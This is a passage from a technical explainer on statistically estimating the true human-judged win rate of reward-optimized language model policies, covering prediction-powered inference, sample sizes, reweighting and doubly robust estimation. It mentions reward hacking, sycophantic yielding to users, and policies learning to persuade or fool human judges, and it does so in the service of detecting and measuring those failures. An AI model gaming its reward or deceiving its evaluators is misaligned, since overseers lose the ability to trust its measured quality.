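The labelled prompts are a random sample, so the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the held-out model is. The correction also measures the held-out model's error directly, including any error it shares with the training reward model.

Statisticians have called this method prediction-powered inference since 2023. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) traces an equivalent method to 2018, when it made human labels only about 10% more efficient because the automatic measures of text quality were poor.

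If the held-out model is inaccurate, the correction can add more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a tuning weight k:

estimate = average of Y + k × (average of f over all prompts − average of f over the labelled prompts)

Setting k to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 ignores the held-out model. The best value depends on how closely f follows Y, which the team can estimate from the labelled prompts. If people and the held-out model agree on 75% of the comparisons in the example, the best k is about 0.49 and the estimate becomes 54.5%. Its standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 for both the human judgements alone and the plain method.

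The labelled comparisons must be new. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the predictor was trained on the same data, its errors look too small and the confidence intervals are too narrow.

### How many comparisons

Teams usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If people truly prefer the optimized policy's response 55% of the time, the number of comparisons they need is

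n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Careless mistakes increase the number of comparisons needed. If people pick the wrong response in a random fifth of comparisons, a true win rate of 55% appears as 53%, and detecting it takes about 2,180 comparisons. Having three people vote on each comparison reduces the mistakes and lowers that number to about 1,250, but this requires about 3,750 judgements, more than if one person judged each of the 2,180 comparisons.

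With the best tuning weight and many more scored prompts than labelled ones, using the held-out model multiplies the number of labels needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between its predictions and the human judgements. Dorner and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method can do better with the same kind of random sample. When each response wins about half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate, minus 1.

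| Agreement with people | Correlation, ρ | Comparisons needed to detect 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 780 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 710 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 590 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 400 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 150 |

Checking whether the held-out score is badly wrong takes fewer human labels than measuring a small improvement. If people and the held-out model disagree on 25% of comparisons, about 390 labels would usually be enough to detect a 7-point overstatement of the win rate, and about 40 would be enough for a 20-point one.

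### The saving shrinks after optimization

Bai and colleagues' reward model was 67% accurate on responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning, down from 74%. If a held-out model's accuracy fell to 67% in the same way, ρ would fall from 0.48 to 0.34, and detecting a 55% win rate would take about 690 comparisons instead of about 600. A team that used the plain method at 67% accuracy would need about 1,030, more than if it ignored the held-out model.

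Selection alone can weaken the correlation between the held-out score and true reward. In the earlier example, where shared and split-specific error each made up a quarter of the variance in scores, the correlation is 0.71 among reference responses to one prompt but only about 0.53 among best-of-16 winners, because the winners differ less in quality. The share of labels saved falls from 50% to 28%. A pilot study on reference responses would therefore underestimate the number of labels needed.

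Dorner and colleagues found a related limit for judges that mark answers right or wrong. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half. In their tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, right-or-wrong judgements saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged a much weaker one. This limit need not apply to win rates near 50%, where a judge can easily agree with people more often than the policy wins, but the limit set by ρ still applies there.

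Human labels are still needed when agreement is high. A held-out model that matches human judgements on 90% of comparisons can overstate a win rate by 10 points if all its mistakes favour the optimized policy.

### Borrowing labels from another policy

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring the held-out model's error once and applying the same correction to later policies can give badly wrong results. A team might do this because collecting labels for every new policy is expensive.

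Fiedler had a language model judge biology answers from two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. Fiedler first used a correction discussed in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects):

true accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

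With one set of labels for both models, the corrected comparison put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval: 49 to 19 points behind). The judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with Qwen's, so one correction couldn't fit both. When Fiedler used the tuned method with separate labels for each model, the estimate put Gemma 15 points ahead. This had the right sign but was three times too large, and its interval still excluded the true difference.

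An optimized policy and its reference policy can differ in the same way, since optimization favours responses that the reward model scores wrongly. A cheaper plan is to reuse the old correction but test it on a few of the new policy's responses. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried this in *Causal Judge Evaluation* with 4,961 prompts and five policies. They used one policy's responses to learn how a cheap judge's scores relate to better labels, then checked whether the average prediction error was still zero on the other four policies' responses. The correction carried over to three policies but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, for which its predictions were 0.31 too high on average.

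With better labels on only 5% of responses, the method ranked pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. But GPT-5 produced those labels, so the experiment can't show whether the method would catch mistakes that language models share. The experiment also didn't include any policies trained against the judge.

### Reweighting old labels

Another way to reuse labels is inverse probability weighting. Each old label counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy would write that response:

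weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

If the new policy writes a response three times as often as the old policy, that response's label counts three times. The weighted average is unbiased as long as the old policy could have written everything the new one writes and the labels weren't used to build the new policy. Because weighting needs no reward model, Bastani and colleagues call it the gold standard when past decisions were random. They reject evaluation by a second model alone.

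For best-of-n, the weights are exact. Take a labelled reference response that outscores a fraction u of the reference responses to the same prompt on the training reward model. If there are no ties, its weight is

n × u^(n−1)

For n = 16, a response at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 13.8, and one at the median gets 0.0005. A developer can therefore estimate the true reward of best-of-16 from old labels, without new human judgements. The only new work is scoring enough reference responses to find each labelled response's percentile, u.

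The price is precision, because most labels count for almost nothing. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With the best-of-n weights, this averages out to (2n − 1)/n² of the original number.

| n | What 1,000 old labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 4 | 438 |
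| 16 | 121 |
| 64 | 31 |
| 256 | 8 |

Reweighting is therefore worthwhile for small n, but for best-of-256 a team could learn as much by labelling eight new responses. Ties make the weights smaller. For example, if a prompt has only two equally likely responses, the better one's weight never exceeds 2. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the KL divergence levels off at log 2 as n grows, well below the value the usual formula gives.

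### Why the weights explode

After reinforcement learning, the weight of a response is the product of one factor per token. Suppose the new policy randomly makes each token either 10% more or 10% less likely than the old one did. The average squared weight is then 1.01 raised to the number of tokens. For responses of 100 tokens, 1,000 old labels are worth about 370 new ones. At 500 tokens they are worth about 7, and at 1,000 tokens less than one. *VESPO* (2026) describes the same exponential growth in training when developers reuse responses from earlier checkpoints, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) calls it the "curse of the horizon".

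The average squared weight is at least e raised to the KL divergence, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. At a divergence of 10, a team would need at least 22,000 old labels to match one new label.

Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, weighted the records of 500 patients to evaluate treatment by a language model. They capped the weight of each treatment step, but the effective sample size was still only 2.1, and one patient accounted for 63% of the total weight.

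Smoothing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Landesberg and Narayan raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80% of the labels, but the weighted estimates still ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, no better than guessing. They blame poor coverage, since only 19% to 49% of the old responses fell in the range typical of the new policies. The probabilities were also unreliable, because a copy of the old policy should have had equal weights and an effective sample size of 100%, but it had one of 26%.

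### Combining weights with predictions

Doubly robust estimation, which Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, apply to fields such as health care and advertising, uses old labels only to correct a model's predictions:

estimate = average of f over the new policy's responses + average of weight × (Y − f) over the old labelled responses

The formula is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. When the labelled responses are a random sample from the new policy, every weight is 1 and the formula becomes the plain correction above.

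The weights can still ruin a correction that uses old labels. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) simulated a case with 1,000 old labels and a very different new policy. Nearly all the weights were close to zero, so the correction almost disappeared and left the model's own error in place. Their alternative gives more weight to old responses that resemble the new ones in meaning, and it had the lowest error of the methods they compared. For reward hacking, though, old labels can't show how people would judge a newly learned exploit that appears in none of the old responses.

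*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) combines prediction-powered inference with doubly robust estimation for decisions made in several steps, such as treating a patient. The method fits a simulator to half of the recorded cases, runs the new policy in it, and corrects the simulated average with reweighted cases from the other half. It then swaps the halves and repeats the procedure, which is called cross-fitting.

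In four settings, their 95% intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of repeated trials. Intervals from methods that treated simulated cases as real data were often tiny and missed the true value. But the valid intervals were seldom much narrower than those from weighting alone. Compared with the narrowest weighting-only intervals, the valid ones were 20% narrower for simulated sepsis treatment, about the same for managing stock, and slightly wider for a running robot and for hospital records.

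A better estimator can't do much to reduce this imprecision. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2016) proves a lower limit on the error when the model of rewards can't be trusted, and both weighting and doubly robust estimation already come within a constant factor of that limit. Hospitals accept the imprecision because trying an untested treatment policy could harm patients, but a language model developer can usually generate new responses safely and pay people to judge them.

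### Which responses to label

A purely random sample is the simplest choice and the easiest to defend, but it can contain very few of the responses where hacking is most likely. A team can label more of those as long as it knows each response's chance of selection and counts each label in inverse proportion to that chance:

estimate = average of f over all N responses + (1/N) × sum of (Y − f) / (chance of selection) over the labelled ones

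Responses on which the two reward models disagree are good candidates for human judgement, because at least one model must be wrong. The best place to look for errors the models share is among responses that both give extreme scores.

Suppose 5% of 10,000 responses fall into these two suspicious groups. The held-out model overrates them by 1 point on average, and its error has a standard deviation of 2. On the other responses, its error averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A random sample of 400 would include about 20 suspicious responses. If the team instead labels 80 suspicious and 320 ordinary responses, and weights each kind by its true share, the correction is as precise as one from about 690 random labels. The team also has four times as many suspicious responses to read.

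Without the weights, the held-out model would look four times as biased as it is, because the suspicious responses are 20% of the sample but 5% of the output. If the model's error varied no more on the suspicious responses than elsewhere, the extra labels there would make the estimate slightly less precise.

Every response needs some chance of being selected for human checking, even if both models give it an ordinary score, because the models can share errors on those responses too. If the second scorer is a general language model, its extreme scores are a poor guide to which responses to check. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that such judges tend to give uniform scores and avoid the extreme categories.

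The team should also fix the selection rule before labelling starts. Most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier judgements don't affect what people label next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which develops a method for ranking models when that assumption fails.

### When the people are wrong

The procedure treats human judgement as the truth, but reward models learn from human judgement, and a policy trained on them may learn what persuades people instead of what is correct. The people checking the policy would then make the same mistake as both reward models, and collecting more labels would make the estimate more precise without correcting that mistake.

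Two experiments described earlier point to this risk. Bakshi and Bose's check on the robot's plans worked less well when the person ranking the plans had also labelled the training data, though their handling of ties contributed. Beigi and colleagues' model gave in to users more often even as its helpfulness score rose. Neither experiment measured whether training had made a policy better at fooling its human judges, so they make the objection plausible but don't show how large the effect is.

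The objection is much weaker where someone can verify the outcome. A program passes or fails a hidden test, however convincing its explanation is. Lyu and colleagues' hidden answer checker could identify worthless answers that the judge had accepted. But hidden tests can miss bugs, and many requests, such as advice on a difficult conversation, have no outcome that anyone can check.

For those, a team can apply the same correction again, using experts to check the crowdworkers as the crowdworkers checked the held-out model. In the first example, the plain estimate was 55%. If experts rejudge 100 of the 400 comparisons and prefer the optimized policy's response 3 percentage points less often than the crowdworkers did on those 100, the estimate falls to 52%.

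A correction that small is hard to measure. If the experts and crowdworkers disagree on 20% of comparisons, the standard error of the correction is 4.5 points, and reliably detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,700 expert judgements. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to people, so the crowdworkers' labels can at most halve that number if their majority vote is less accurate than the model it judges.

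Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *CANDOR* that imperfect expert annotations can worsen estimates of a treatment policy. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to judge how well language models handle executives' decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers, and that the original experts may not be available when a new model comes out. A team should therefore have the same people judge responses from the reference and optimized policies side by side, rather than compare a new panel's ratings with an old panel's.
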